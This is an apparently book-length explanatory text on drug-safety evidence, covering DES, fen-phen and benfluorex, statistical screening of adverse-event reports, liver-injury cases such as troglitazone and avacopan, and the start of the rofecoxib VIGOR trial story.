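In *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed In Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (2011), Hoover, Hyer and colleagues combined three American cohorts with 4,653 exposed daughters and 1,927 unexposed women. Four exposed daughters had developed clear-cell cancer, compared with 0.102 cases expected from national rates. At those rates, the chance of seeing four or more cases is about 1 in 240,000. The table gives the cumulative risks, up to age 45 for problems with fertility and pregnancy and up to 55 for the cancers.

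| Outcome | Exposed daughters | Unexposed women | Extra cases per 1,000 exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cell cancer | 0.1% | close to 0 | about 1 |
| Breast cancer at 40 or older | 3.9% | 2.2% | about 17 |
| Ectopic pregnancy (outside the womb), among women who had been pregnant | 14.6% | 2.9% | about 120 |
| Infertility | 33.3% | 15.5% | about 180 |
| Premature birth, among women who had given birth | 53.3% | 17.8% | about 350 |

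These cohorts also help show whether troubled pregnancies, rather than DES, caused the harm. One cohort consisted of children from the Chicago trial, where doctors had not reserved DES for women with problems. Hoover reports that exposure roughly doubled the rate of adverse outcomes in that cohort, much as in the other two. The mothers' earlier problems are therefore unlikely to explain most of the damage, though there were too few clear-cell cancers (four) to repeat the check for that disease alone.

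Researchers have studied sons less, but several studies and a meta-analysis point to an increased risk of testicular cancer (Titus, Hatch and colleagues, 2024, *Benign and Malignant Outcomes in the Offspring of Females Exposed In Utero*).

It is still uncertain whether DES harms the grandchildren of women who took it. Mice whose mothers were exposed in the womb have more tumours, which is a reason to look for the same effect in people. Titus and colleagues used mothers' reports on about 8,600 children to compare cancer rates between children whose mothers had been exposed to DES in the womb and children whose mothers had not. They found no overall increase in cancer (relative rate 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.45).

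They also questioned 964 exposed granddaughters and 529 unexposed women directly. Four of the exposed women and one of the unexposed had borderline ovarian tumours (growths of low malignant potential). The estimated rate was 3.46 times as high among the exposed, but the confidence interval ran from 0.37 to 32. Breast cancer was less common among the exposed, with two cases compared with six among the unexposed. Both comparisons rest on few cases, so neither is strong evidence that a grandmother's use of DES changes her granddaughter's risk.

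None of the 964 granddaughters reported clear-cell cancer. By the rule of three, their risk could still be as high as 1 in 321, so the study could not rule out a risk equal to their mothers', which was roughly 1 in 1,000. Most of the women were under 30 when they joined, too young for most cancers to have appeared. There is no good evidence so far that DES causes cancer in grandchildren, but it is too early to say that it does not.

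### If the cancer had been common

Clear-cell cancer was one of the least frequent harms of DES, but doctors found it first because it was so unusual in young women. Suppose DES had instead caused a more common cancer at the same rate, one extra case per 1,000 daughters, raising the total from 20 to 21 per 1,000. By the formula in the previous section, researchers would have needed about 315,000 exposed and 315,000 unexposed women for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Herbst would have had no reason to find his patients unusual, because 20 of every 21 exposed women with the cancer would have developed it without DES.

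Hoover and colleagues counted 61 breast cancers among 3,693 exposed daughters and 21 among 1,647 unexposed women. After adjustment, the rate among the exposed was 1.82 times as high, but the confidence interval was wide, from 1.04 to 3.18. If the central estimate is right, DES caused about 17 breast cancers for every clear-cell cancer, yet the evidence for the link to breast cancer is far weaker and took decades of follow-up to collect.

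Mental illness is similarly hard to link to DES. In 1983, a follow-up of a British trial, *A randomized double-blind controlled trial of the value of stilboestrol therapy*, found that family doctors reported psychiatric illness about twice as often in the children of treated mothers as in the children of untreated mothers. The paper argues that chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the finding was unexpected and needs confirmation from other studies. Without the untreated group, nobody would have had reason to connect a grown child's depression with DES.

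A large enough case-control study can detect a common harm if the drug raises the risk substantially. If 10% of mothers had taken DES and it doubled their daughters' risk of breast cancer, about 18% of patients' mothers would have taken it. A study with around 280 patients and 280 controls would then have an 80% chance of finding the link. A study of that size is feasible, but someone would first have to think of asking a 45-year-old woman with breast cancer which pills her mother took while pregnant.

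## Case series and heart scans: fen-phen and benfluorex

Leaking heart valves are much more common than clear-cell cancer in young women, and many people have a slight leak without knowing it. Researchers therefore had to scan users of fen-phen, an American diet drug combination, and compare them with other people to measure the damage it caused. More than a decade later, researchers had to do the same for benfluorex, a French diabetes drug.

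### Twenty-four women

Fenfluramine and phentermine both suppress appetite. The FDA had approved each drug but not the combination, which doctors prescribed off-label. In *Valvular Heart Disease Associated with Fenfluramine–Phentermine*, Connolly, Crary and colleagues (1997) explain that the combination appealed because the two drugs together might work as well as either alone, at lower doses and perhaps with fewer side effects. In 1996, doctors wrote more than 18 million prescriptions for the drugs, according to NEJM Clinician (1997).

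Ultrasound technicians who scanned hearts at a practice in Fargo, North Dakota, were the first to suspect a problem. Connolly and colleagues then described 24 women with leaking valves and no history of heart disease. They were 44 years old on average and had taken fen-phen for about a year. Five needed valve replacements, according to *Fenfluramine*, a review of the drug. CDC's *Cardiac Valvulopathy Associated with Exposure to Fenfluramine or Dexfenfluramine* (1997) reported that the damaged tissue resembled that of patients with carcinoid tumours, which release serotonin. Fenfluramine suppresses appetite by acting on the brain's serotonin system, so the resemblance suggested how it might damage valves.

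The cases became public on July 8, 1997, and the FDA wrote to 700,000 health workers and institutions asking them to report others. Doctors soon reported more than 100. The FDA also gathered heart scans of users. Many had leaking valves although they felt well, but the FDA had no comparison group. On September 15, the manufacturer withdrew fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine, a drug made from one of fenfluramine's two mirror-image forms. Phentermine, which acts mainly on a different chemical messenger, stayed on sale.

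In *Anorectic drugs and valvular heart disease*, the cardiologist Allan Klein called the withdrawal "proper and prudent" but wrote that nobody yet knew for certain whether the drugs caused the damage. He was right on both points. The FDA had good reason to act on unusual cases in patients taking diet pills, but it could not tell from those cases how many users the drugs had harmed.

### Which leaks to count

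*Valve Disease and Diet Pills*, a 1998 article for family doctors, cites scans of 4,352 healthy adults aged 23 to 35. The mitral valve, between the two left chambers of the heart, leaked in 10.9% of them, and the aortic valve, where blood leaves the heart, leaked in 1.2%. Most leaks were mild. Researchers who counted every leak would find that 11 or 12% of healthy young adults had one. If they counted mitral leaks only when they were at least moderate, the figure would fall to about 2%.

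Suppose a drug gives 4 in every 100 users a valve leak serious enough to meet the narrower definition. By that definition, valve disease triples, from 2% to 6%. If researchers count every leak, the same damage raises the rate by only a third, from about 12% to 16%.

*Valvular regurgitation and surgery associated with fenfluramine use* (Dahl, Allen and colleagues, 2008) applied the narrower definition to 5,743 users whom one clinic scanned between 1997 and 2004. It found valve disease in 19.6% of the women and 11.8% of the men. These rates are far above 2%, but people who take diet pills are heavier than the young adults in the earlier study, and researchers had very little data on how often obese people's valves leak.

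The longer people had taken fenfluramine, the more often Dahl and colleagues found valve leaks, so a study of people who took it for two months should find less damage than a study of two-year users. Doses also varied, from 20 to 220 mg a day among the first 24 women. Users the clinic scanned earlier had more leaks than those it scanned later. Some valves may have recovered after people stopped taking the drug, or people with symptoms may have come in first.

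Three studies with comparison groups appeared in 1998. Two compared users with similar non-users, and the third was a trial of dexfenfluramine against a placebo. According to *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease* (Frachon, Etienne and colleagues, 2010), all three supported a link but differed on how strong it was and how much it mattered to patients. Whether a faint valve leak counts as mild is partly subjective, and a doctor who knows that a patient took fen-phen may judge differently. The people reading the scans in *Valvular abnormalities and cardiovascular status following exposure to dexfenfluramine or phentermine/fenfluramine* (2000) therefore did not know who had taken the drugs.

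### How the drugs damage valves

The body turns fenfluramine into norfenfluramine. Researchers later found that norfenfluramine stimulates the 5-HT2B receptor, a protein on heart valve cells that normally responds to serotonin. The stimulated cells multiply and the valve thickens until it no longer closes properly. This explains why the women's valves looked like those of patients whose tumours release serotonin.

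The mechanism also let researchers predict which other drugs might be dangerous. Doctors had found valve disease in three patients taking pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease that stimulates the same receptor. Two case-control studies then linked valve leaks to pergolide and to the related drug cabergoline.

### Benfluorex and the warnings about it

The French company Servier sold benfluorex as Mediator from 1976, for overweight people with diabetes and people with abnormal blood fats. Benfluorex also turns into norfenfluramine in the body. According to the court judgment excerpted in Prescrire's *Mediator° disaster* (2024), Servier had been looking for a new derivative of fenfluramine, but in 1969 it decided to stop describing benfluorex as an appetite suppressant. In 1993, a study for the company found that normal doses of benfluorex and fenfluramine produced the same levels of norfenfluramine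 in the blood.

Servier also sold fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine in France until both left the market in September 1997. Mediator stayed on sale, and about 300,000 French people a year were still taking it in the late 2000s. The table follows Servier's chronology, except for the detail about the 1999 patients, which comes from the judgment.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1998 | French and European regulators open investigations |
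| 1999 | Doctors report two patients harmed while taking no suspect drug except Mediator: one with valve disease, one with pulmonary arterial hypertension (dangerously high pressure in the lung arteries) |
| 2001 | Servier proposes a study after a request from the European regulator |
| 2003 | Spanish doctors publish a case of valve disease; Servier stops selling Mediator in Spain and Italy |
| 2005 | A French committee decides that the cases of pulmonary arterial hypertension are not a significant signal |
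| 2008 | The French regulator authorises two generic versions |
| 2009 | The French regulator suspends Mediator and the generics |

Servier says it withdrew Mediator from Spain and Italy for commercial reasons. TRT World's *French drug company accused of favouring profits over lives* reports that the company withdrew it from Switzerland, Spain and Italy between 1997 and 2004, while authorities there were asking about side effects. *Drug-Induced- or Rheumatic- Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Exposed to Benfluorex* attributes the Italian and Spanish withdrawals to evidence of harm. It dates the Italian one to 2004 and the Spanish one to 2005, which is later than TRT World reports. One French doctor who raised concerns in 1998 testified that he was bullied into retracting them.

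### Frachon's investigation

Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, began investigating Mediator (benfluorex) after treating an obese patient in 2007 who later died. She and her colleagues first reported five patients with pulmonary arterial hypertension and one with severe valve disease, all of whom had taken benfluorex. They then ran a case-control study.

Frachon and colleagues started with 682 patients admitted to their hospital with a leaking mitral valve between January 2003 and June 2009. The records gave a cause for 636 of them, such as an infection or a torn cord in the valve. Another 19 files were too incomplete to classify, which left 27 patients with no known cause. The researchers matched each of the 27 with two patients of the same sex and similar age whose leak had a known cause. Nurses who did not know which group a patient belonged to then asked patients and their family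 doctors about past medicines.

| | Took benfluorex | Did not take benfluorex |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained leak | 19 | 8 |
| Explained leak | 3 | 51 |

The odds of having taken benfluorex were 19 to 8 in the first group and 3 to 51 in the second. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 40.4. For a rare illness, an odds ratio is close to the relative risk.

Confounding could explain part of this. The patients with unexplained leaks were heavier and more often diabetic, so doctors were more likely to give them benfluorex. A third of them had also taken dexfenfluramine. After adjustment for weight, diabetes and dexfenfluramine, the odds ratio was 17.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 83. The study was too small to give a precise figure, but even the lowest value in that range is a large increase. All three benfluorex users in the comparison group had started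 the drug only after doctors found their leaks.

The small number of exposed patients also helps explain why doctors took so long to notice. The 19 patients amounted to about three a year, in a hospital that saw roughly 100 patients a year with leaking mitral valves. To see the pattern, a cardiologist would have had to ask every patient with a leaking valve about a diabetes pill.

France took benfluorex off the market on November 26, 2009, partly because of this study, which had not yet been published. France's national health insurer also found that people with diabetes were admitted to hospital for valve disease more often if they had taken benfluorex. The insurer's data covered the whole country rather than one hospital, but insurance records seldom include a patient's weight.

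A randomised trial removed that weakness. *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* describes REGULATE, a Servier trial that compared benfluorex with pioglitazone in people with type 2 diabetes. New or worse valve leaks appeared in 82 patients on benfluorex and 33 on pioglitazone, an odds ratio of 2.97. Most were of the lowest grade and none caused symptoms. The odds ratio is much lower than Frachon's 17.1, at least partly because the trial counted even the slightest leaks, many of which appear without any drug. Benfluorex also controlled blood sugar less well than pioglitazone.

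### How many people died

The French regulator estimated in November 2010 that Mediator had killed about 500 people in 33 years, as FACUA's *La Sanidad francesa reconoce que un medicamento para la diabetes causó 500* (2010) reported. Another study that year suggested 1,000 to 2,000 deaths. In 2013, court-appointed experts attributed 220 to 300 short-term deaths and 1,300 to 1,800 longer-term deaths to valve disease, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

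Researchers estimated these deaths from how much extra valve disease the drug had caused among its users and how many of those patients had died of it, rather than counting them one by one. The results depend heavily on how long after someone took the drug a death still counts, and on whether the risk found in recent users also applied to people who took it in the 1980s. Servier accused the 2013 experts of incompetence and bias and asked the appeal court for a new report. About 5 million people took Mediator, so even 2,000 deaths would be 1 in 2,500 users.

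It is also hard to establish whether the drug harmed a particular patient, partly because the damage can look like the after-effects of rheumatic fever, which many older people had as children. According to Servier (2026), courts or their experts had examined 993 civil claims by July 31, 2026, and attributed the illness to Mediator in 263 of them. The company says it has offered 4,549 patients a total of €293.4 million.

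### Why it took twelve years

Servier's lawyer Nathalie Carrère told Le Quotidien du Pharmacien that there was no warning signal and no proven risk before 2009. The regulator's lawyers accepted some responsibility but said Servier had misled the authorities.

The best support for Servier's account is that the regulator saw no significant signal in 2005 and authorised generic versions in 2008. But Servier knew more than the regulator. The appeal judges found that the company had not volunteered the 1993 blood results, even when it applied to renew Mediator's approval in January 1997.

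The regulator's defence is also incomplete. A French medical journal had pointed out the chemical similarity between benfluorex and fenfluramine as early as 1977. According to Prescrire's *France's Mediator° trial* (2021), a Paris court ruled in March 2021 that by September 1998 the agency had enough information to withdraw Mediator. The court fined the agency €303,000, and the agency did not appeal.

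The way officials assessed individual cases also hid the problem. Reports of pulmonary arterial hypertension in patients taking Mediator went back to 1989, but those patients had also taken other drugs. Assessors blamed dexfenfluramine each time, probably because they thought of Mediator as a diabetes drug. A second dangerous drug can go unnoticed for years if assessors always blame the one they already suspect.

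Regulators can't ban every chemical relative of a harmful drug, because a small change to a molecule can remove a side effect. But benfluorex not only resembled a drug that had just left the market, it also produced the same metabolite at the same levels. Proof that it damaged heart valves came later, but by 1997 there was already a strong case for warning doctors and scanning users' hearts.

The Cour d'appel de Paris (2023) similarly held that Servier should at least have disclosed the risk of pulmonary arterial hypertension from 1995 and of valve disease from 1997. It upheld the 2021 convictions for aggravated deception and involuntary manslaughter and injury, and added convictions for fraud and for improperly obtaining the drug's approval. The court fined six Servier companies about €9.2 million and ordered them to repay health insurers about €415.6 million. It sentenced the former executive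 Jean-Philippe Seta to four years in prison, three suspended and one to be served at home under electronic monitoring. It did not find that Servier had deliberately breached a specific safety duty. Servier announced an appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases.

In an earlier civil case, the Cour de cassation had rejected the argument that a company may wait for proof. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the judges held that a well-documented suspicion was enough to oblige Servier to inform patients and doctors. They upheld an award of €7,650 to a woman with valve disease who had started taking Mediator in 2006, nine years after fenfluramine left the French market.

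## Reports sent to regulators: how they are counted, and what they showed about liver injury

French assessors read the early reports on Mediator one patient at a time, and each time they could attribute the illness to another drug. Regulators can also count reports across a database to see whether an illness is reported more often with one drug than with others. Counting can reveal a pattern that nobody reading single cases would notice, but the counts depend on which doctors and patients chose to report.

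Liver injury is a good test of the method because it is the most common reason for withdrawing a medicine. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) attributed 81 of the 462 withdrawals (18%) to it. Case reports were the best evidence available for 71% of all 462 withdrawals, but for only 9 of the 26 withdrawn products launched between 2000 and 2008.

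### From a doctor to a database

Suppose a woman's skin turns yellow six weeks after she starts a new drug. Her doctor suspects the drug and tells the manufacturer or the FDA. A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, a person making the report, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. If the reaction is serious and missing from the label, a US company that receives the report must send it to the FDA within 15 days. Staff translate the doctor's words into standard terms, so that "yellow skin" and "icterus" both count as jaundice, and add the report to the database. Reviewers then read individual reports and run statistical screens on the whole database.

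Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* that many reports omit the dose, the dates, or the patient's other medicines or illnesses. A reviewer needs these details most when deciding whether the drug was responsible.

### Counting the reports

Suppose a database holds a million reports, 1,000 of them about the new drug.

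| | Liver failure | Any other reaction |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | *a* = 20 | *b* = 980 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 2,000 | *d* = 997,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 2% of the reports on the new drug and 0.2% of the reports on all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio divides the first share by the second:

[*a*/(*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (20/1,000) ÷ (2,000/999,000) ≈ 10

A common rule of thumb flags a drug for checking if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test indicates that chance is an unlikely explanation.

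The ratio is unreliable when there are few reports. If a second drug has only ten reports and one of them is of liver failure, its share is 10% and its ratio is about 50. That is about five times the first drug's ratio, but it comes from a single patient.

Bayesian shrinkage deals with this by first assuming that a drug has an average share of liver failures, and moving away from that assumption only as reports accumulate. One common version adds half a report to both the actual number of reports and the number expected under that assumption, then divides the first by the second. For the first drug, reviewers would expect about 2 reports and have 20, so the adjusted ratio is 20.5 ÷ 2.5, or about 8. For the second, they would expect 0.02 and have one, so the ratio is 1.5 ÷ 0.52, or about 3, and the first drug now correctly ranks higher.

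### What the ratio leaves out

Twenty liver failures would be 1 in 500 users if 10,000 people took the new drug, and 1 in 500,000 if 10 million did. The ratio is 10 in both cases because it is calculated only from reports.

Under-reporting makes even the count of cases uncertain. If doctors report 5% of reactions, whatever the drug and whatever the illness, the 20 reports stand for 400 liver failures. The ratio stays at 10, since every number in the table has shrunk equally. In practice, doctors are more likely to report some reactions than others, and the ratio then moves for reasons that have nothing to do with the liver:

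| What happens to the new drug's reports | Liver failure | Other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 980 | 10 |
| Reviewers find that ten of the liver reports are duplicates | 10 | 980 | 5 |
| News coverage doubles the reports of liver failure | 40 | 980 | 20 |
| Patients send in 9,000 reports of a mild rash | 20 | 9,980 | 1 |

In the last row, the drug is just as dangerous to the liver as before, but the signal has vanished.

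A high ratio doesn't establish cause either. Hammad and colleagues describe an early count with a disproportionate number of reports of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among people taking cholesterol-lowering statins. An FDA investigation and later studies found no increase in risk. Another count linked SGLT2 inhibitors, a newer group of diabetes drugs, to sudden kidney injury. The link disappeared when researchers compared them with other diabetes drugs, and later studies suggested that they may protect the kidneys.

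### One American database

In early 2026, the FDA launched a single Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The agency had been handling about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, covering products from drugs and vaccines to medical devices, pet food and e-cigarettes. It planned to have all seven in AEMS by the end of May, and it now publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter.

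A reviewer should find it easier to search one system than seven, and outsiders no longer have to wait months for new reports. But AEMS doesn't show how many people use a product, and it doesn't fix under-reporting.

Faster publication will probably also produce more false alarms. Hammad and colleagues cite a review of 100 studies based on such counts, 78 of which did not clearly define the cases, the reactions or the comparison. They want regulators, companies and academics to agree on which findings should become public before anyone has checked them. All four work for the drug company Takeda, and drug companies gain when fewer suspicions about their products are published. Their complaint about poor studies is fair, but Irène Frachon was an outsider too, and her work helped to get Mediator off the market. Letting people like her look at the reports seems worth some false alarms.

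### How reviewers judge a liver injury

Some drugs, such as paracetamol, damage the liver of almost anyone who takes enough. Idiosyncratic liver injury affects only a few of the people who take a drug at ordinary doses, so trials usually miss the worst cases.

A reviewer with a single report first checks whether the injury began after the patient started the drug and improved when she stopped. The reviewer then considers whether viral hepatitis, alcohol, gallstones or any other medicine she was taking could have caused it. Restarting the drug would be the most informative test, but it could kill her, so the reviewer usually settles for a grade such as "possible" or "probable".

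Blood tests show how serious the injury is. Damaged liver cells leak enzymes, chiefly ALT and AST, and a moderate rise in their blood levels is common and often harmless. Bilirubin, the yellow waste product that causes jaundice, builds up when the liver can no longer clear it. The liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman observed that when a drug damages liver cells badly enough to cause jaundice, at least one patient in ten dies. The FDA turned this observation into Hy's law, a test used in clinical trials. A patient meets it if ALT or AST is at least three times the upper limit of normal, bilirubin is more than twice the limit, blocked bile flow doesn't explain the jaundice, and doctors can find no cause other than the drug.

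Hy's law lets researchers estimate the risk of an injury they have not yet seen. If 2 patients in 2,500 meet its criteria and a tenth of such patients die or need a transplant, the drug will cause about one death or transplant in every 12,500 users. The FDA considers one patient who meets the criteria in a trial programme worrying, and two a strong sign that the drug can cause liver failure.

### Troglitazone and two later withdrawals

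Troglitazone was the first of the group of diabetes drugs that includes rosiglitazone and pioglitazone. The FDA approved it in January 1997. In its trials, 1.9% of about 2,500 patients had ALT above three times the limit, compared with 0.6% of those on placebo, and two patients became jaundiced. The calculation above uses these figures. Nearly 2 million Americans went on to take the drug, so the estimate implies about 150 deaths or transplants. Because it rests on only two patients, the true number could easily have been several times higher or lower. Still, the trials did show the liver injury that usually precedes liver failure, though they showed no liver failure itself.

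Reports of liver failure arrived within months, mainly from the United States and Japan. Glaxo Wellcome launched troglitazone in Britain in October 1997 and withdrew it on December 1. The FDA had the same reports but kept the drug on sale with stronger warnings and regular liver tests, which it made more frequent over the next two years.

Few British patients had started troglitazone, whereas hundreds of thousands of Americans were taking it, some of whom had been able to cut down on insulin. The American decision made sense if regular tests could catch liver damage in time. FDA staff later reviewed 94 reports of liver failure and found 19 patients who had gone from a normal liver to irreversible damage within a month. A monthly test can easily miss an injury that fast, and many patients never had all the tests. On this evidence about testing, the British decision was better. The manufacturer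 withdrew troglitazone in March 2000, when rosiglitazone and pioglitazone were already on sale and appeared much safer for the liver.

Liver tests also failed to protect users of ximelagatran, a blood thinner. In long-term trials, almost 8% of patients had ALT above three times the limit, against about 1% on the older drug warfarin. The FDA refused to approve it in 2004. Some European countries allowed short courses after joint surgery. Then a trial patient developed severe liver injury after finishing a 35-day course, which tests done only during treatment would have missed. AstraZeneca withdrew the drug in February 2006.

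Australia withdrew the painkiller lumiracoxib in 2007 after eight reports of serious liver injury, including two deaths and two transplants. Researchers later found that people with a particular variant of an immune gene were at much higher risk. A drug can therefore cause an injury that very few of the people who take it develop.

### Avacopan: the liver evidence

Avacopan, sold as Tavneos, treats ANCA-associated vasculitis, a group of rare diseases in which the immune system attacks small blood vessels, often in the kidneys and lungs. The FDA approved it in October 2021. Some agency experts had opposed approval, partly because of "limited safety data", according to Hilzenrath's *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (2026). The trial had already shown liver injury, so the label included instructions for doctors to test patients' livers every four weeks for six months,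 and the FDA ordered a further safety study.

By autumn 2025, that study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. If none of the 21 had a liver injury, the risk could still be as high as 13%. Even with no injuries among all 300, it could be as high as 1%.

Most of what regulators now know about severe cases came from spontaneous reports. In a safety alert of March 31, the FDA (2026) described 76 cases of liver injury with reasonable evidence that avacopan was the cause. Of these patients, 54 were hospitalized and eight died. Biopsies showed that seven of the 76 had vanishing bile duct syndrome, in which the small ducts that drain bile from the liver disappear, and three of those seven died. The FDA collected the cases from its own database, the company's files and medical journals up to October 9, 2024, almost 18 months before the alert.

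The agency's notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists 72 of the 76 cases as possibly caused by avacopan and only four as probably caused by it. "Reasonable evidence" is a strong term for a case graded only as possible. But each grade applies to a single patient, and all 76 cases would need some other cause for avacopan to have caused none of them. If it caused a quarter of the possible cases and half of the probable ones, it would have injured 20 people.

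The injuries also began at similar times. In the 73 cases with a recorded date, they started between 22 and 140 days after the first dose, with a median of 46 days. Timing alone doesn't show which drug was responsible, because patients often start several medicines together when they begin treatment for vasculitis. Amgen (2026), which bought avacopan's developer ChemoCentryx in 2022, makes this point in defending the drug. By January 2026, it knew of 15 biopsy-confirmed cases of vanishing bile duct syndrome. Eight of those patients had also taken an antibiotic combination that can cause the same damage, but the other seven had not. Doctors had also been giving this combination to vasculitis patients for years before avacopan existed, so if it were the main cause, they should have been seeing these cases all along.

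A comparison group makes it less likely that the milder injuries were a coincidence. In an interim analysis of a German and British study, 8.3% of patients on avacopan had a liver injury, compared with 2% of those on other treatment. All the injuries were mild or moderate. The patients weren't randomly assigned, but doctors followed both groups instead of waiting for someone to file a report.

Amgen accepts that avacopan can harm the liver, but argues that doctors can manage the risk and that the severe cases are concentrated in Japan. Of the 191 cases of liver injury it had recorded by January 2026, 165 came from Japan and three from the United States. Of its 31 reports of vanishing bile duct syndrome worldwide, 27 came from Japan and none from the United States or Europe. Amgen (2026) also says on its patient page that it knows of no American deaths linked to serious liver injury from the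 drug.

Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Amgen estimates that patients had taken avacopan for about 6,500 patient-years in the United States and 19,000 elsewhere. At the other countries' reporting rate, the United States would have had about 64 reports of liver injury and 11 of vanishing bile duct syndrome. Amgen suggests genetic susceptibility as one explanation and also points to the Japanese label, which until this year lacked instructions on how often to test the liver or when to stop the drug. Both explanations are plausible, and lumiracoxib is a precedent for genetic susceptibility.

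Some of Amgen's figures fit this account less well. Serious liver abnormalities were about as common in a Japanese follow-up study (5.3%) as in the international trial (5.4%), so any special susceptibility may apply only to the rarest and worst injuries. The US count is also uncertain. The FDA had found five US cases by October 2024, but Amgen's list from more than a year later has only three, presumably because the two use different criteria. Even if none of more than 8,000 American patients has had vanishing bile duct syndrome, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 2,700, and that assumes doctors recognised and reported every case.

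Avacopan also shows a gap in Hy's law, which excludes injuries caused by blocked bile flow. Of the 60 patients whose blood tests showed the type of injury, 38 had blocked bile flow, alone or combined with damage to liver cells. The original US label had doctors measure alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that rises when bile is blocked, but based its rules for stopping the drug on ALT, AST and bilirubin. The FDA now advises stopping if alkaline phosphatase exceeds twice the limit, if ALT or AST exceeds three times the limit, or if the patient develops jaundice or itching. It also recommends a test at two weeks. None of the recorded injuries began before day 22, so the lower thresholds will probably help more than the extra test.

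Doctors could have had some of this information sooner. Amgen says it asked the FDA in April 2024 to add vanishing bile duct syndrome to the label, answered the agency's questions that November and heard nothing more. If so, the FDA bears much of the blame for the delay. But Amgen had chosen a procedure that needed the agency's prior approval. In April 2026, after the alert, it used a faster procedure, and the new label took effect 30 days later. Amgen could perhaps have used that procedure two years earlier.

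More deaths have been reported since the FDA's count. In April, news emerged that 20 patients in Japan had died after taking avacopan, most from causes related to vanishing bile duct syndrome, according to BioSpace's *Amgen deploys patients to defend troubled Tavneos in FDA hearing request*. Amgen's Japanese partner, Kissei, advised doctors not to start new patients on the drug, then quickly reversed that advice.

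### The separate dispute over whether avacopan works

Regulators are trying to remove avacopan because of concerns about ADVOCATE, the single trial behind its approval, not because of the liver injuries. The trial compared avacopan with the steroid prednisone in 331 patients. On January 16, 2026, the FDA asked Amgen to withdraw the drug because of how ChemoCentryx had handled nine of those patients, and Amgen refused, according to BioSpace's *Amgen Will Not Heed FDA Request To Withdraw Rare Disease Drug Tavneos*.

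According to the Federal Register notice, the first analysis, in November 2019, found no significant difference in the share of patients still in remission after a year (*p* = 0.10). Two ChemoCentryx employees, who by then knew which treatment each patient had received, picked nine patients for reassessment and had a statistician confirm that the changes they expected would make the result significant. A doctor who did not know the treatments then reclassified five avacopan patients as in lasting remission, and the *p*-value fell to 0.013. ChemoCentryx gave the FDA only the second result.

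Amgen says the reassessment corrected real errors, and that staff had already noticed four of the nine before anyone saw the results. That may be true, but the employees had searched mainly among patients recorded as not in remission, so they would not have found mistakes that favoured avacopan. None of the three prednisone patients they chose could have changed the one-year result.

Amgen later paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute to reassess the whole trial without knowing who had received which drug. Duke found lasting remission in 61.4% of avacopan patients and 52.4% of prednisone patients, a difference that narrowly missed the trial's threshold for showing that avacopan was better (*p* = 0.028, against a required 0.025). Avacopan did meet the test for being no worse than prednisone, and patients on it took far less steroid. Steroids cause infections, diabetes and bone loss, so taking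 less could benefit patients. However, the FDA had told ChemoCentryx in 2016 that it would have to show avacopan was better.

This affects how much risk to the liver is worth accepting, but not how likely it is that avacopan caused the injuries. The FDA argues that no such risk is acceptable without a demonstrated benefit.

### Decisions in Europe, Britain and the United States

The *New England Journal of Medicine* has retracted the trial paper (BioSpace, *Amgen continues to defend Tavneos as global regulatory pressure mounts*). The European Union revoked avacopan's authorisation in early August 2026, and its regulators described "serious breaches" of the trial's protocol (Kansteiner, 2026, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*).

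Britain's regulator, the MHRA (2026), barred new patients from starting treatment as of September 1 because it no longer trusted the evidence that the drug works. Existing patients have six months to change treatment, and the agency intends to revoke the licence on March 1, 2027.

On April 30, the FDA formally proposed withdrawing avacopan on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence it works and that the application contained untrue statements. In July, Amgen asked the agency to drop the proposal or hold a hearing, and submitted comments from patients who fear going back to high doses of steroids. One wrote that she would watch her liver but needed "the hope of living a good life". The FDA has not made a final decision, so American doctors can still prescribe the drug.

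## Randomised trials after approval: rofecoxib and rosiglitazone

Doctors seldom report a heart attack as a suspected side effect, because it usually seems ordinary for the patient's age. *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol, 2001) reports that in October 2000 the FDA's database held 26 American reports of heart attacks in people taking the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) and 37 in people taking a similar drug, celecoxib (Celebrex). Pharmacies were filling more than 100 million prescriptions a year for the two drugs. If a million people take a harmless painkiller for a year and 8 in every 1,000 have a heart attack anyway, there will be 8,000 heart attacks. If the drug caused a few thousand more, no doctor could tell which ones they were. The reports gave no reason to worry about rofecoxib in particular, but a randomised trial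 did a month later.

### VIGOR

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, but blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers, so Merck developed rofecoxib to block only COX-2. However, COX-1 also helps blood to clot, and COX-2 helps the body make a substance that prevents clots. A drug that blocks COX-2 alone could therefore make clots more likely.

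The FDA approved rofecoxib in May 1999. Its trials had lasted three to six months and enrolled people at low risk of heart disease, as Karha and Topol (2004) report in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*.

Merck then ran the VIGOR trial to show that rofecoxib was gentler on the stomach than naproxen. The trial randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to one of the two drugs and followed them for a median of nine months (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000, *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*). The rofecoxib dose was twice the highest approved for long-term use. The table combines the trial's stomach results with the heart data that later became public.

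| Outcome | Rofecoxib (4,047 people) | Naproxen (4,029 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Perforation, blockage or severe bleeding in the upper gut | 16 | 37 |
| Any serious clotting event, including heart attack and stroke | 45 | 20 |
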